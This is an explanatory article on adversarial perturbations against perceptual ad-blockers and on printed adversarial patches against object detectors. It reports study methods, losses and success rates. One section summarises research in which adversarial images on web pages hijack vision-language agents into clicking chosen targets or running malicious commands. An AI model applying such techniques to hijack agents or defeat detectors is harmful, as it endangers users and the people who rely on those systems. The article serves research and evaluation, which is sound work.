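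Tramèr and colleagues trained their imitation of Sentinel on news websites from the G20 countries. The model shrinks each screenshot to 416 by 416 pixels and takes about two-thirds of a second to analyze it on an ordinary processor. A screenshot covers only what is in the window, so the ad-blocker needs another one when the user scrolls. The model is 256 MB, nearly 150 times the size of Percival.

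Tramèr and colleagues tested all three designs on pages from ten leading news websites, before any attack:

| System | Missed | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-Highlighter's logo matching | 3 of 41 logos | 3 of 824 other images | Under 4 seconds per page |
| Percival's network | 3 of 33 ads | 2 of 7 other frames | 11 ms per image, as measured by Din and colleagues |
| Imitation of Sentinel | 6 of 30 ads | 2 in 20 screenshots | About 0.67 seconds per screenshot |

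The rows can't be ranked against each other, because finding a logo is a different task from finding an ad, and the samples are small. But they show that the page-based design, which doesn't need the page's code, worked reasonably well on sites it hadn't been trained on. Publishers also have the most reason to use a universal perturbation against this design.

### What became of Sentinel and Percival

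There is no sign that eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, ever released Sentinel. By 2022 its engineers were training models on page code instead. eyeo's *Project Moonshot* describes the training data as "basically the entire website without the images and videos". The team had moved away from computer vision because it was inefficient, according to WeAreDevelopers' *Shoot for the moon*, a summary of a talk by the engineers. eyeo's *AI engineering the future of ad filtering* (2023) reports that models of page structure performed better and were more robust than visual ones. The company needed predictions within milliseconds, which would have ruled out anything as slow as the imitation of Sentinel.

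Adblock Plus has dropped even its code-based models. One of its filters, described in eyeo's *hide-if-classifies*, hid any page element that a machine-learning model classified as an ad. According to eyeo's *Snippets Support by Platform*, the company has since removed that filter and an older machine-learning one. Adblock Plus still supports a filter that matches images against a fixed pattern, but this is closer to Ad-Highlighter's logo search than to a trained network. In August 2026, Adblock Plus's help pages described a product built from rules that block requests, rules that hide elements, and small scripts for harder cases.

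Percival seems to have remained a research project. Brave, which employed some of the researchers, presents it on its website as a paper, and Topciu includes it in a list of machine-learning ad-blockers that were never widely adopted. He says they failed because filter lists are mature and very effective, because good training data is expensive while volunteers maintain the lists for free, and because attackers can fool specialised models. The research on adversarial examples may therefore have helped a little to keep visual ad-blockers off the market, although cost and speed were probably bigger obstacles.

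So a publisher who wants to get past the popular ad-blockers in 2026 still has to evade filter lists, most directly by changing the page's code. Perturbing the pixels would have almost no effect.

### Small vision-language models

Interest in visual ad-blocking has revived a little with vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and produce a written answer. Developers can now try the idea without training a classifier from scratch. In an hour or two, Topciu built a prototype that sent screenshots of social-media posts to such a model. He first used it to hide political posts, not ads. He then turned it into a new kind of filter rule, in which an ordinary rule selects elements of the page and the model checks whether a screenshot of each matches a description such as "product advertisement".

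Topciu found the visual method very accurate, but it took 10 to 15 seconds, far too long for someone waiting to read a page, so his extension blurs the element while checking it. The extension still needs a filter list, because a page has thousands of elements and checking them all would be slow and expensive. AdGuard offers it publicly as an experiment, separate from its main products.

TheGarageDev's *Minus-v0.1* is a smaller model made for this one job. It has 450 million weights and runs on the user's own graphics processor inside a Chrome extension. The extension gives it a picture of a page element and asks whether it is an advertisement. The model computes a score for every word it might produce next, and the extension uses only the scores for "Yes" and "No":

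p(ad) = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Scores of 3 for "Yes" and 1 for "No" give a p(ad) of 0.881, just above the 0.88 the extension requires to cover a bare image. It requires only 0.60 for an iframe or a container that looks like an advertising space, so the page's code still influences the decision. The user sees a flashcard for learning a foreign language in place of the ad.

Minus's developer, TheGarageDev, claims that it finds 98.0% of ads in a set of 999 web images, with 11 false alarms. In a month of live browsing, the developer found that about 90–94% of the elements Minus covered with flashcards were ads. The developer also says it works less well outside English-language pages and can mistake a news article's picture of an ad for a real ad. The download is about 430 MB, more than 200 times the size of Percival, and anyone, including publishers, can obtain it.

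### Did Chrome's new rules change anything?

Google has spent several years replacing Manifest V2, the older system that governs what Chrome extensions can do, with the more restrictive Manifest V3. The full version of uBlock Origin depends on Manifest V2. Chrome 150, scheduled for 30 June 2026, removed the last setting that kept such extensions working, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*. Topciu says that the new system makes filter lists harder to update. If the lists became less effective as a result, visual methods might look more attractive.

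So far the effect on visual ad-blocking appears to be small. The main phase-out of Manifest V2 was already over by 2025, and the 2026 change only closed the remaining workarounds. Nothing changed for people using mainstream ad-blockers built for Manifest V3, according to Gadget Hacks' *Chrome ad blockers stop working in Chrome 150*. The developers of Adblock Plus, AdGuard and uBlock Origin had all produced such versions before the phase-out began, according to Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins*. But eyeo had to overhaul how it delivered and ran its machine-learning models to comply with the new rules.

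Ad-blocker developers are discussing AI more than they used to, which AdGuard's *Google's Gemini blocked billions of bad ads* (2026) attributes to the rapid progress of AI, not to Chrome. The company expects AI to supplement filter rules in the near future, not replace them, because of its cost and speed. Some of the available visual tools have hardly any users. The Chrome Web Store page for *Ad Detector Extension*, which comes from an academic project and spots ads in YouTube videos, lists three users.

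## How does one perturbation defeat an ad-blocker on many pages?

A publisher can hide ads from a page-based ad-blocker on many pages with a single faint mask. The publisher makes the mask by running the ad-blocker's model on a few hundred pages and adjusting one shared pattern until the model stops finding ads on them. Tramèr and colleagues built such a mask, along with several narrower attacks, and tested them on their imitation of Sentinel.

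### A screenshot that nobody fully controls

The publisher, the ad network and, on social media, the users each fill part of the screenshot. Each can alter only their own part. They must do so through the page's HTML and CSS because the ad-blocker takes the screenshot on the reader's machine.

Tramèr and colleagues write x ⊙ δ for a page x with the perturbation δ applied to it. Depending on the attack, this means adding δ to the pixels of the region the attacker controls, or replacing that region with δ. The attacker then looks for the δ that minimises

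Σ L(x ⊙ δ), summed over the training screenshots x

where L is a loss that measures how far the attack still is from succeeding. This is the same method as for photographs, except that the attacker's region is fixed in advance and the training screenshots stand in for everything the other contributors might supply.

For attacks meant to work on any site, the researchers computed the perturbation from 200 screenshots of news websites and tested it on 20 others. The test screenshots showed the front page and one article from each of ten leading news sites, and no site or ad appeared in both sets. For attacks on a single site, they used 180 training and 20 test screenshots from the sports section of the BBC's website.

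### A loss over 10,647 boxes

Several of the detector's 10,647 candidate boxes usually overlap the same ad, so suppressing only the most confident one would leave the next to take its place. The evasion loss therefore covers all of them:

L(x ⊙ δ) = Σ over all boxes b of max( conf(b) − (τ − κ), 0 )

Here conf(b) is the confidence of box b, τ is the detector's threshold and κ is some slack. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the attacker is trying to get every box down to 0.4. Suppose that three boxes have confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3:

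| Confidence | Calculation | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | below 0.4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.7** |

If the perturbation lowers the top two boxes to 0.45, the detector no longer reports an ad, but the loss is still 0.1, so the optimiser keeps lowering them. The extra reduction leaves a margin for new pages, where the confidences may be a little higher than in training. The box at 0.3 adds nothing to the loss, so the optimiser does not target it.

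The loss pushes down the confidence score of every box on the page, wherever the ads are, so the attacker needs no labelled ads. This suits a publisher whose code can't read the ads on its own pages.

To create false detections, the researchers reversed the loss:

L(x ⊙ δ) = Σ over all boxes b of max( (τ + κ) − conf(b), 0 )

The same three boxes now contribute 0, 0 and 0.3, because only the last is below 0.6. A single box above 0.5 is enough to make the ad-blocker remove something, so this attack can succeed while the loss is still very large.

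### The page-wide mask

The publisher's mask is an image laid over the entire page at 1% opacity. For each colour value, the browser computes

new value = 0.99 × old value + 0.01 × mask value

so the change is 0.01 × (mask value − old value). Both values lie between 0 and 255, which means that no pixel value can change by more than 2.55, or about 2.6 levels out of 255. A white pixel under a black part of the mask goes from 255 to 252.45. A mid-grey pixel at 128 can't move by more than 1.28 in either direction.

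The change thus depends on what is underneath, unlike the fixed pattern that attackers add to photographs. On every blank part of the page, the attack can darken the white background but not lighten it, and after rounding it can use only four pixel values, from 252 to 255.

Tramèr and colleagues computed a small tile and repeated it across the page, because a mask as large as the page would be a big file and would fit only one screen size. One CSS setting puts the mask on top of everything else, and another lets clicks pass through to the page below. The browser blends the mask with the page, so the mask also changes the ads, which the publisher can't access.

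With the mask in place, the detector found none of the 30 ads in the 20 test screenshots. It had missed six of them before the attack, so the mask hid the other 24. The mask still worked when the researchers scrolled or resized the window in Chrome.

A limit of 2.6 levels is very tight for a universal perturbation. Attacks on ImageNet classifiers have typically used 10. Tramèr and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but a smaller perturbation probably worked because news pages resemble each other much more than photographs of a thousand kinds of object do. The detector also had only one class to recognise and had learned it from just 2,901 images.

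They made another mask to overload the ad-blocker. On every test site, it caused the detector to draw abnormally large boxes or to miss real ads. An ad-blocker that acted on those boxes would blank out much of the page, and its users would probably switch it off. (The paper says that this mask came from the evasion loss, but that is presumably a slip, since the reversed loss is the one that creates boxes.)

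### Attacks tailored to one site

An ad-blocker's developers could look for a transparent layer covering the page and disable it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also tried attacks that are harder to notice but each work on only one site. On the BBC's sports pages, they altered a strip of white background of 40 by 1,020 pixels directly below an ad, changing no pixel value by more than 3. The strip takes up about 2% of a 1920 by 1080 screen. The attack succeeded on all the test pages, even though it left the ad itself unchanged.

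The perturbation worked because YOLOv3 uses the entire image to score each box. The researchers mapped which pixels most affected the detector's output and found them mainly around the ads. The detector had apparently learned where ads sit in a page's layout more than what they look like. People mostly judge an ad by its content, so this is far from the idea that perceptual ad-blocking sees a page as a person does. Because the pixels the detector relies on are mainly outside the ads, the publisher controls them.

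Tramèr and colleagues had difficulty making one perturbation for all ads on all sites. They also attribute this to the ad-blocker's reliance on layout, since an ad network doesn't control what surrounds its ads. Their perturbation for the ads on the BBC pages changed no pixel value by more than 4.

The paper reports a 95% success rate for this attack in its summary table but 100% in the text. With 20 test screenshots, the two figures may differ by a single page. Nothing else in the paper shows which is correct, so the lower figure is safer to cite.

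### Honeypots

Publishers can also use a perturbation to find out who is running an ad-blocker. Tramèr and colleagues put one in a small footer at the bottom of the window. The detector mistook something on the page for an ad in 19 of the 20 test screenshots, and the method still worked when the page was scrolled. A less conspicuous honeypot, hidden in the header of the BBC pages, worked every time.

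The publisher still has to detect that the ad-blocker removed the honeypot, normally with a script that checks whether the element is still on the page. An ad-blocker built into the browser could defeat this check by covering the element on the user's screen and leaving the page's code alone. Most ad-blockers are extensions, which have less power. An extension would have to replace the browser functions that scripts use to inspect the page with versions that report the original content. The publisher could then get clean copies of those functions from a new iframe, or measure the delay that the replacements cause. Tramèr and colleagues outline these tactics but don't test them.

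Honeypots make the mask harder to counter. If a developer lowers the detector's threshold to catch more masked ads, the detector will also catch more honeypots, and if they raise it to ignore honeypots, it will let more ads through.

### Blocking somebody else's post

Tramèr and colleagues also show how one Facebook user could use the ad-blocker against another. Jerry uploads a slightly altered image, which appears near a post by Tom. The researchers computed the alteration to maximise the detector's confidence that a box covering Tom's post contains an ad. The ad-blocker then hides Tom's post from its users. Jerry can't remove Tom's post through Facebook, but the ad-blocker has permission to change anything on the page.

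The paper demonstrates this attack on an example page and gives no success rate. Jerry can't choose which posts will appear next to the image, so a practical attack would need an image that works beside many different posts, which Tramèr and colleagues didn't test.

### Which of the attacks were universal?

The paper's abstract reports 100% success against seven ad detectors, but the researchers used universal perturbations on only one, the imitation of Sentinel, so it would be a mistake to cite the overall result as evidence for them. The other six detectors process a single logo or image frame at a time, and ordinary per-input attacks were enough.

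| Attack | Attacker | What one perturbation covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-wide mask | Publisher | Any page on any news site | No ads detected in 20 screenshots |
| Strip below an ad | Publisher | BBC pages with a similar layout | 100% |
| Perturbation on the ads | Ad network | All ads on the BBC pages | 95% or 100% |
| Honeypot footer | Publisher | Any page on any news site | 19 of 20 pages |
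| Image that blocks another post | Facebook user | One example page | Demonstration only |
| Altered AdChoices logo | Ad network | One logo | 100% |
| Altered ad against Percival | Ad network | One ad | 100% |
| Noise added to a radio ad | Broadcaster | One recording | Demonstration only |

The attacks on logos had to get past three methods, of which average hashing is the simplest. The researchers adapted an existing attack for Ad-Highlighter's text reader, but they needed a new one for SIFT, an older image-matching algorithm. SIFT picks out distinctive points in an image, such as corners, and compares them with those of a stored logo. It accepts a match when the nearest stored point is much closer than the next nearest, so the researchers altered the logo to shrink that gap. SIFT's calculation is hard to differentiate, so they used repeated trials to estimate which way to change the pixels.

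These were per-input attacks, but an ad network could reuse an altered logo almost as freely as a universal perturbation, because the same few versions of the AdChoices logo appear on many ads. Some altered logos fooled both SIFT and the text reader, although the researchers had computed them for only one of the two.

Changes of at most 2 levels per pixel value were enough to defeat Percival. The researchers confirmed this in Percival's own modified browser, where an altered ad stayed visible and two plain-looking white boxes disappeared. The radio attack targeted AdblockRadio, a program that monitors a station and lowers the volume during ads. Noise about 5,000 times weaker in power than the broadcast hid the ads in the program's demonstration podcast.

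### How far do the results reach?

The main weakness of the study is that its target was only an imitation of Sentinel. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make it a fair substitute. The author who built the detector didn't communicate with those who designed the attacks, and the detector performed well on ten sites it hadn't seen in training. But the researchers made its training pages by removing the ads from real news pages and pasting in others, which may have encouraged the detector to learn layouts. Sentinel's training data came from Facebook, where ads look much like ordinary posts, and Tramèr and colleagues think Sentinel was less likely to have learned layouts. The strip below the ad might therefore have failed against Sentinel.

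They also computed and tested each universal perturbation on the same detector. That is reasonable for a publisher who has downloaded the ad-blocker, but it doesn't show whether the perturbation would still work after the next update or against a competitor's product. The test sites were all news sites, and 20 screenshots are too few to distinguish a success rate of 100% from one somewhat lower. The ad-blocker in these experiments also never responded to the attack.

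There is good evidence that one publisher's mask can defeat one known detector on many unfamiliar pages. An ad network is in a weaker position because it would have to know in advance which site each ad would appear on.

### Do newer ad-blockers have the same weakness?

Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of an ad-blocker that uses a vision-language model. Topciu mentions Percival's vulnerability to adversarial images but measured only the accuracy and speed of his own prototype. TheGarageDev also reports results only for unaltered ads, but notes that browser resizing can shift Minus's score in borderline cases, so small pixel changes can matter even without an attack.

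Other recent work on detecting ads is related but does not fill the gap. *XBIDetective* (2025) found that a vision-language model was 86% accurate at identifying ads in website screenshots, but it studied differences between browsers, not attacks. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) simulates advertisers trying to evade detection, but its ads are text passages in chatbot answers, and the advertisers evade the detector by changing the writing style.

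The most relevant experiments concern web agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. As with an ad-blocker, an attacker can usually control only part of what the agent sees. *SnapGuard* (2026), a study of how to detect attacks on these agents, distinguishes a content provider, who can supply an image such as a product photo, from a website owner, who controls the page. These roles closely match those of the ad network and the publisher.

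#### A website owner against an agent

The attack in *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest equivalent of the page-wide mask. A website owner adds a faint perturbation to the page to make a visiting agent click on a point the owner chooses. With changes of up to 16 levels, the attack succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against agents based on five open models.

This perturbation is universal in a narrower sense than the mask on news sites. Wang and colleagues computed a new one for each page and varied the monitor and the agent's previous actions. It also worked when the user phrased the request differently. A publisher would have trouble applying it the same way, because their code reads the page's pixels, adds the perturbation and writes the result back, and a publisher's code normally can't read the ads. The mask avoids this problem because the browser does the blending.

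Wang and colleagues also found a practical problem that the ad-blocking study doesn't examine. Computers adjust colours to suit the monitor, so the pixel values in a screenshot can differ from those in the page. Earlier attacks that ignored this adjustment had a success rate of zero in their experiments. They solved the problem by training a small network to imitate the adjustment for each monitor. A mask that changes pixel values by less than 3 levels could be especially vulnerable to this adjustment, although an ad-blocker that captures the page inside the browser might avoid it.

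#### A single image against an agent

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for why an attacker needs a universal perturbation. The researchers attacked an agent that operates a Windows computer, using an altered image that covered about a seventh of the screen, either as part of the desktop wallpaper or as a picture in a social-media post. They designed the image to make the agent output a short malicious program, which the computer would then run.

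Images computed for one user request and one screen always worked on that combination and often worked with other requests, but never worked on other screens. Images computed over every combination of 12 requests and 12 screens worked on new requests and new screens every time when random variation in the model's answers was switched off, and 75% to 90% of the time when it was switched on. These images took 20,000 to 28,000 steps to compute, compared with 600 to 3,000 for the images computed on a single combination.

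The screens in this experiment varied, but the altered image always stayed in the same place. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) varied its position in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. Their attacker supplies one picture on a shopping or booking site, such as a product photo, and wants the agent to choose the pictured item over its competitors.

Moving the picture can change the label that the attack must produce. Many agents label every clickable item on the page, and the model replies with the label of the item it chooses. The attacker's item might be number 3 on one page and number 7 on the next, so a perturbation that always produces "3" would often select a competitor. Han and colleagues rebuilt the page at every step of the optimisation with different neighbouring items and a different position, and changed the target label to match. The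 agents then chose the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, although they had chosen another item in all of those cases before the attack. New page layouts lowered the rate by at most 8.1 percentage points. An earlier attack, computed on a single screenshot, succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on new layouts.

The perturbation in this study is made for one image, so it is universal across pages but not across images. Tramèr and colleagues' ad network had a harder task, because it needed one perturbation that worked on all its ads.

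#### What carries over to ad-blocking

These attacks depend heavily on knowing the model. Han and colleagues' perturbations worked 81% to 94% of the time on models closely related to the one they had used, but only 5% to 24% of the time on models from other families. Aichberger and colleagues' image failed even on an unseen version of the Llama model they had attacked, although they could make one image work on three versions by optimising it for all three.

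A vision-language ad-blocker is easier to attack if the publisher knows which model it uses. Minus's weights are public, so a publisher could attack the exact model, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that a mask might even survive a modest update to it. Topciu tried both cloud models and models that run on the user's computer. If users could choose among them, a publisher wouldn't know which one it had to fool. That would avoid the worst of the white-box problem, but users would have to send screenshots to another company or wait longer for an answer.

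In another respect, attacking an agent is harder than evading an ad-blocker, because the attacker has to make the model produce an exact command and the rest of the software has to carry it out. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attack succeeded at each stage, using a fixed patch of 700 by 500 pixels on a web page to make agents run harmful commands. Across 600 cases, the patch produced the intended text 84.5% of the time. The agent's software recognised this as the intended action in 47.0% of cases, and the harm occurred in 20.3%.

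An advertiser has nothing comparable to lose, because an ad stays on the page unless the ad-blocker acts. Minus, for example, covers a bare image only if p(ad) reaches 0.88, which requires the "Yes" score to exceed the "No" score by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 1.99. An ad with a p(ad) of 0.98 has a lead of about 3.89, so the attacker has to reduce the lead by 1.9. For an ad in an iframe, where the requirement is only 0.60, the reduction would have to be about 3.5. A suitable evasion loss would be

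max( score(Yes) − score(No) − 1.99 + κ, 0 )

which has the same form as the loss for YOLOv3's boxes, with a single score to lower instead of 10,647. An ad network could minimise it separately for each ad. A publisher that can't read the ads would again need one mask for all of them, and the mask would show up in any screenshot of the visible page. Whether changes of 2 or 3 levels would be enough is unknown: the successful attacks on agents mostly used 16, and in Han and colleagues' tests on shopping sites, halving that to 8 reduced the success rate from 93.8% to 73.2%.

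## How is one patch made to work in any scene, and does it work outside the laboratory?

One patch can work in many scenes because the attacker computes it on many scenes, pasting it into each training picture at a random place, size and angle. The page-wide mask on news sites relied on the same kind of averaging, but the browser always put that mask exactly where the publisher wanted it. A patch also has to work after printing, in changing light and at an unknown distance from the camera, and it often loses most of its effect under these conditions.

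### Pasting the patch

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues set out to make a sticker that anyone could print and put beside any object to make a classifier report a class the attacker chose. They described the pasting as a function A(p, x, l, t), where p is the patch, x is a photograph, l is a location in it and t is a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size. The function transforms the patch and then overwrites the photograph's pixels at that location. If a patch pixel with the value 250 lands on a photograph pixel with the value 120, the new value is 250, whereas a faint mask with ε = 10 could have raised it only to 130.

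The attacker then looks for

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the target class and E is the average over randomly drawn photographs, locations and transformations. Unlike the average behind Athalye and colleagues' turtle, this one also runs over photographs, so the patch can't depend on any particular background.

The attacker finds the patch with averaged gradient steps, as for a mask. The formula averages the logarithm of the target class's probability, which penalizes bad failures heavily. Suppose one patch gives the target class a probability of 99% in half of all placements and 1% in the rest, while a second patch gives it 50% everywhere. Both average 50%, but the average logarithm is −2.31 for the first patch and −0.69 for the second, so the second scores higher.

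Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) showed in *LaVAN* how much the averaging matters. They first computed each square patch for one photograph and one position. Most of these patches worked, but moving one by a single pixel brought back the original label. When they instead drew a new position and one of only 100 training photographs at every step, the patches worked on photographs and in positions they hadn't been computed for.

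In the best-known demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the network VGG16 classifies an image of a table with a banana and a notebook on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When someone puts a sticker made with an ordinary colour printer on the table, the classification changes to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the five classifiers on which the researchers had computed the patch. They published photographs and a video of the printed sticker but no success rate for it.

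### How large does a patch have to be?

For the measurements in *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues used software to paste patches into pictures. They tested each patch size on 400 photographs, placing the patch at a random position in each. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was far less effective than the computed patches.

According to Karmon and colleagues' summary of these results, a patch had to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time against a known model, and a disguised patch had to cover about 35%. Brown and colleagues disguised the patch by shaping it like a peace sign and penalising departures from a tie-dye pattern.

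Patches sound smaller than they are when their size is given as a percentage of the picture's area. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and 16% of that is 8,028. A circle with that area has a radius of √(8,028/π), or about 50.6 pixels, so it is about 101 pixels across.

| Share of the picture's area | Diameter of a circular patch | Share of the picture's width |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36 pixels | 16% |
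| 10% | 80 pixels | 36% |
| 16% | 101 pixels | 45% |
| 35% | 150 pixels | 67% |

If a shop camera takes square pictures and its view is 4 metres wide where the patch hangs, the patch would have to be 1.8 metres across to cover 16% of the picture. So a small sticker on a table only works if the camera is close to it.

Karmon and colleagues needed much less area. Their patches covered about 2% of the picture (42 by 42 pixels out of 299 by 299) and didn't touch the main object. With pixel values that a screen can display, the patches made the Inception v3 classifier choose the target class in 74.1% of tests on new photographs. However, for these tests they always put the patch in the bottom right corner, never rotated or resized it, and never printed it. The much larger patches of Brown and colleagues had to work after being moved, rotated, resized and printed.

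The target class also made a large difference. On pictures of bananas, Inception v3 gave "baseball" an average score of 0.98 with the baseball patch, but the volcano patch only raised "volcano" to 0.06. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a class with a distinctive local texture, such as a baseball's stitching, is easier to reproduce in a small square than one that depends on overall shape. Nearly every patch worked poorly on some kinds of pictures. On academic gowns, even the baseball patch only raised "baseball" to 0.18.

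### Does the patch have to stand out?

Brown and colleagues attributed the attack's success to how people train classifiers. A training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which item is the most prominent. A patch can work by being more prominent to the network than any real object. On this view, the classifier outputs "toaster" instead of "banana" because the patch triggers the toaster label more strongly than a real toaster would.

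Karmon and colleagues tested whether the patch captures all of the network's attention by working out which pixels would have to change to restore the original label. If it did, those changes should have been concentrated on the patch. In one case the classifier labelled a sports car "iPod" with 98% confidence, yet the changes fell mostly on the front of the car and its surroundings.

They repeated the test on 1,400 combinations of photograph and displayable patch. The square region containing the largest single change overlapped with the patch in less than 1% of them, whereas a randomly chosen region of that size would overlap with a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. When they instead chose the region with the largest total change, the figure was a little over 5%, about twice the chance rate.

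This is good evidence that a patch need not stand out on a map of the network's gradients, which matters to anyone who hopes to find patches that way. It is weaker evidence about what causes the error. The patch is responsible, since covering it would restore the label. But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and a tiny change to a patch that already dominates the result may do very little. Brown and colleagues' explanation could therefore still be right in some form. Karmon and colleagues themselves noticed that their patches contained fur, eyes and other features of the target class, as if each were a miniature of it.

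### Hiding a stop sign or a person

An object detector labels each object separately, so a toaster patch shouldn't stop it from detecting a banana. Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would label the patch a toaster without changing its output for the rest of the picture. To hide an object, an attacker has to lower the detector's scores for the boxes around it, as the publisher's mask did with ads.

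Stop signs were an early target because they all look alike. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) tested two attacks on the detector YOLOv2: a full-size poster laid over a real sign, and a pair of rectangular stickers. Indoors, the detector missed the sign in 85.6% of video frames with the poster and 85.0% with the stickers. Outdoors, the rates fell to 72.5% and 63.5%. Each rate is based on 215 to 247 frames, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so there were far fewer independent tests. The researchers also made a sticker that caused YOLOv2 to detect a stop sign where there was none.

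People are harder to hide because they differ in build, clothing and pose. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presents a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of their body. Its target is also YOLOv2, which divides the picture into a grid and proposes five boxes per cell. A picture of 416 × 416 pixels has a 13 × 13 grid, which gives 845 boxes. Each box has a score for each class and an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object.

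They minimised

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

where α and β are weights chosen by trial. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture. L_nps adds up, over every pixel of the patch, the distance to the nearest colour that a printer can produce. L_tv measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, which steers the computation towards smooth areas of colour.

To get training data, Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch onto the middle of every person it found. They rotated the patch by up to 20° each way and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise. This method needs no hand-labelled pictures, so an attacker with footage from one camera could compute a patch for that scene.

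| Patch pasted onto each person | People YOLOv2 still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower both scores | 39.31% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The first row is 100% by definition, because the detector's own boxes served as the correct answers. Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector label the person as something else, and one patch that lowered both this score and the objectness score came to resemble a teddy bear. Lowering objectness alone avoided this problem. The second row matters because a square of meaningless noise hid 13% of people just by covering part of them.

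Thys and colleagues then printed the patch and filmed people holding it. They report that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but they didn't measure how often it succeeded.

### What printing and viewing do to a patch

A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and daylight or a street lamp shifts the colours it does print. The camera also captures less detail of the patch as it gets farther away. Suppose a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60° field of view. At 5 metres the view is about 5.8 metres wide, so a 40 cm patch is 133 pixels wide. At 20 metres it is 33 pixels wide. If the detector then shrinks the picture to a width of 416 pixels, only about 7 pixels remain across the patch, and turning the patch 60° away from the camera halves that number.

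*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 94 attacks and found that most research on adversarial examples is still purely digital because of problems like these. Averaging over rotations and brightness helps a patch keep working, but only if the simulated changes resemble the real ones.

They may not. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) took patches made by two existing methods and measured how confident two detectors remained in the objects behind them:

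| Detector | No patch | Patch added by software | Same patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

For YOLOv3, the software version lowered confidence by 0.41 and the printed version by 0.08, so about a fifth of the effect remained. For Faster R-CNN, about a quarter remained. Both detectors would still have reported most of the objects. Less of the effect may be lost if patches are designed for printable colours from the start.

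Physical tests can also make a patch look more effective than it is. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) includes a small trial of a printed patch meant to hide bottles from the detector YOLOv5. Without the patch, YOLOv5 detected the bottles with over 90% confidence. With it, YOLOv5 labelled the bottle a chair from 40 cm straight ahead and a television monitor from 50 cm at a slight tilt. When the researchers moved the patch to two other bottles, YOLOv5 still labelled both as bottles, one with a confidence of 0.81. The paper lists those two results as a wrong or low-confidence box, which is a much weaker effect than hiding the bottle. The results also suggest that the patch was far from universal, even among bottles seen from half a metre away.

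*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that papers often present isolated successes, which don't show where a patch stops working. It instead uses a controlled test with life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with fixed lighting. The researchers display the patches on a screen, which lets them compare many quickly but excludes the effects of printing.

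### Comparing simulation with reality

Researchers have had to test patches either on a few real objects or in thousands of crude simulations. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and Li, 2022) offers a middle option, a benchmark of over 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. Its software fits a patch to each sign's position and angle and adjusts it to the light in the photograph. Earlier digital tests mostly ignored these factors, so their results could be misleading. According to the 2023 version of *REAP*, physical trials are usually too small to support statistical conclusions or comparisons between papers.

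*REAP* makes simulation more realistic, but it is still simulation, so it can't show how much effectiveness a patch loses when printed. *AdvScene* (2026), which reconstructs real places from photographs so that a tester can vary the conditions in them, has the same limit. Its survey of earlier work mentions APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in natural scenes.

The most careful direct comparison of simulated and physical success rates is in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which tested printed decals seen by aerial cameras from almost straight above. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%. The physical test was too small to produce a precise rate, but it set an upper limit of 13.3%. The test therefore found no gap between simulation and reality, though a physical rate of 2% would also have been consistent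 with that limit. Both figures are far below the success rates that most papers on patches report.

The physical part of the study used a scaled setup that reproduced the decal's apparent size, but not the air between the camera and the ground or the movement of an aircraft. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) came closer to a full test by filming printed patches on and around parked and moving cars, in sun and shade, from heights of about 40 and 60 metres.

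The study of decals also found that much of the reported success in this setting comes from putting any object of that size on the target. The random-noise row from Thys and colleagues' experiment shows the same effect. Many demonstrations don't test a plain patch of the same size, so they can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the target.

### Detectors in 2026

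Researchers still report strong results against detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches while they went about normal activities on camera, and the researchers say the detection system completely failed to notice them. They also tested printed patches 24 cm square from different viewpoints and describe the success rates as high. One pattern worked in several scenes, which is the kind of universality a wearer needs.

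*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success. The researchers photographed printed examples, then put patches in real scenes and filmed them. In both papers, the people who designed the attack also chose the scenes and ran the tests. The results are strong evidence that printed patches can work on newer detectors, but they don't show how often a patch would work on an untested camera.

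### CaptionFool and vision-language models

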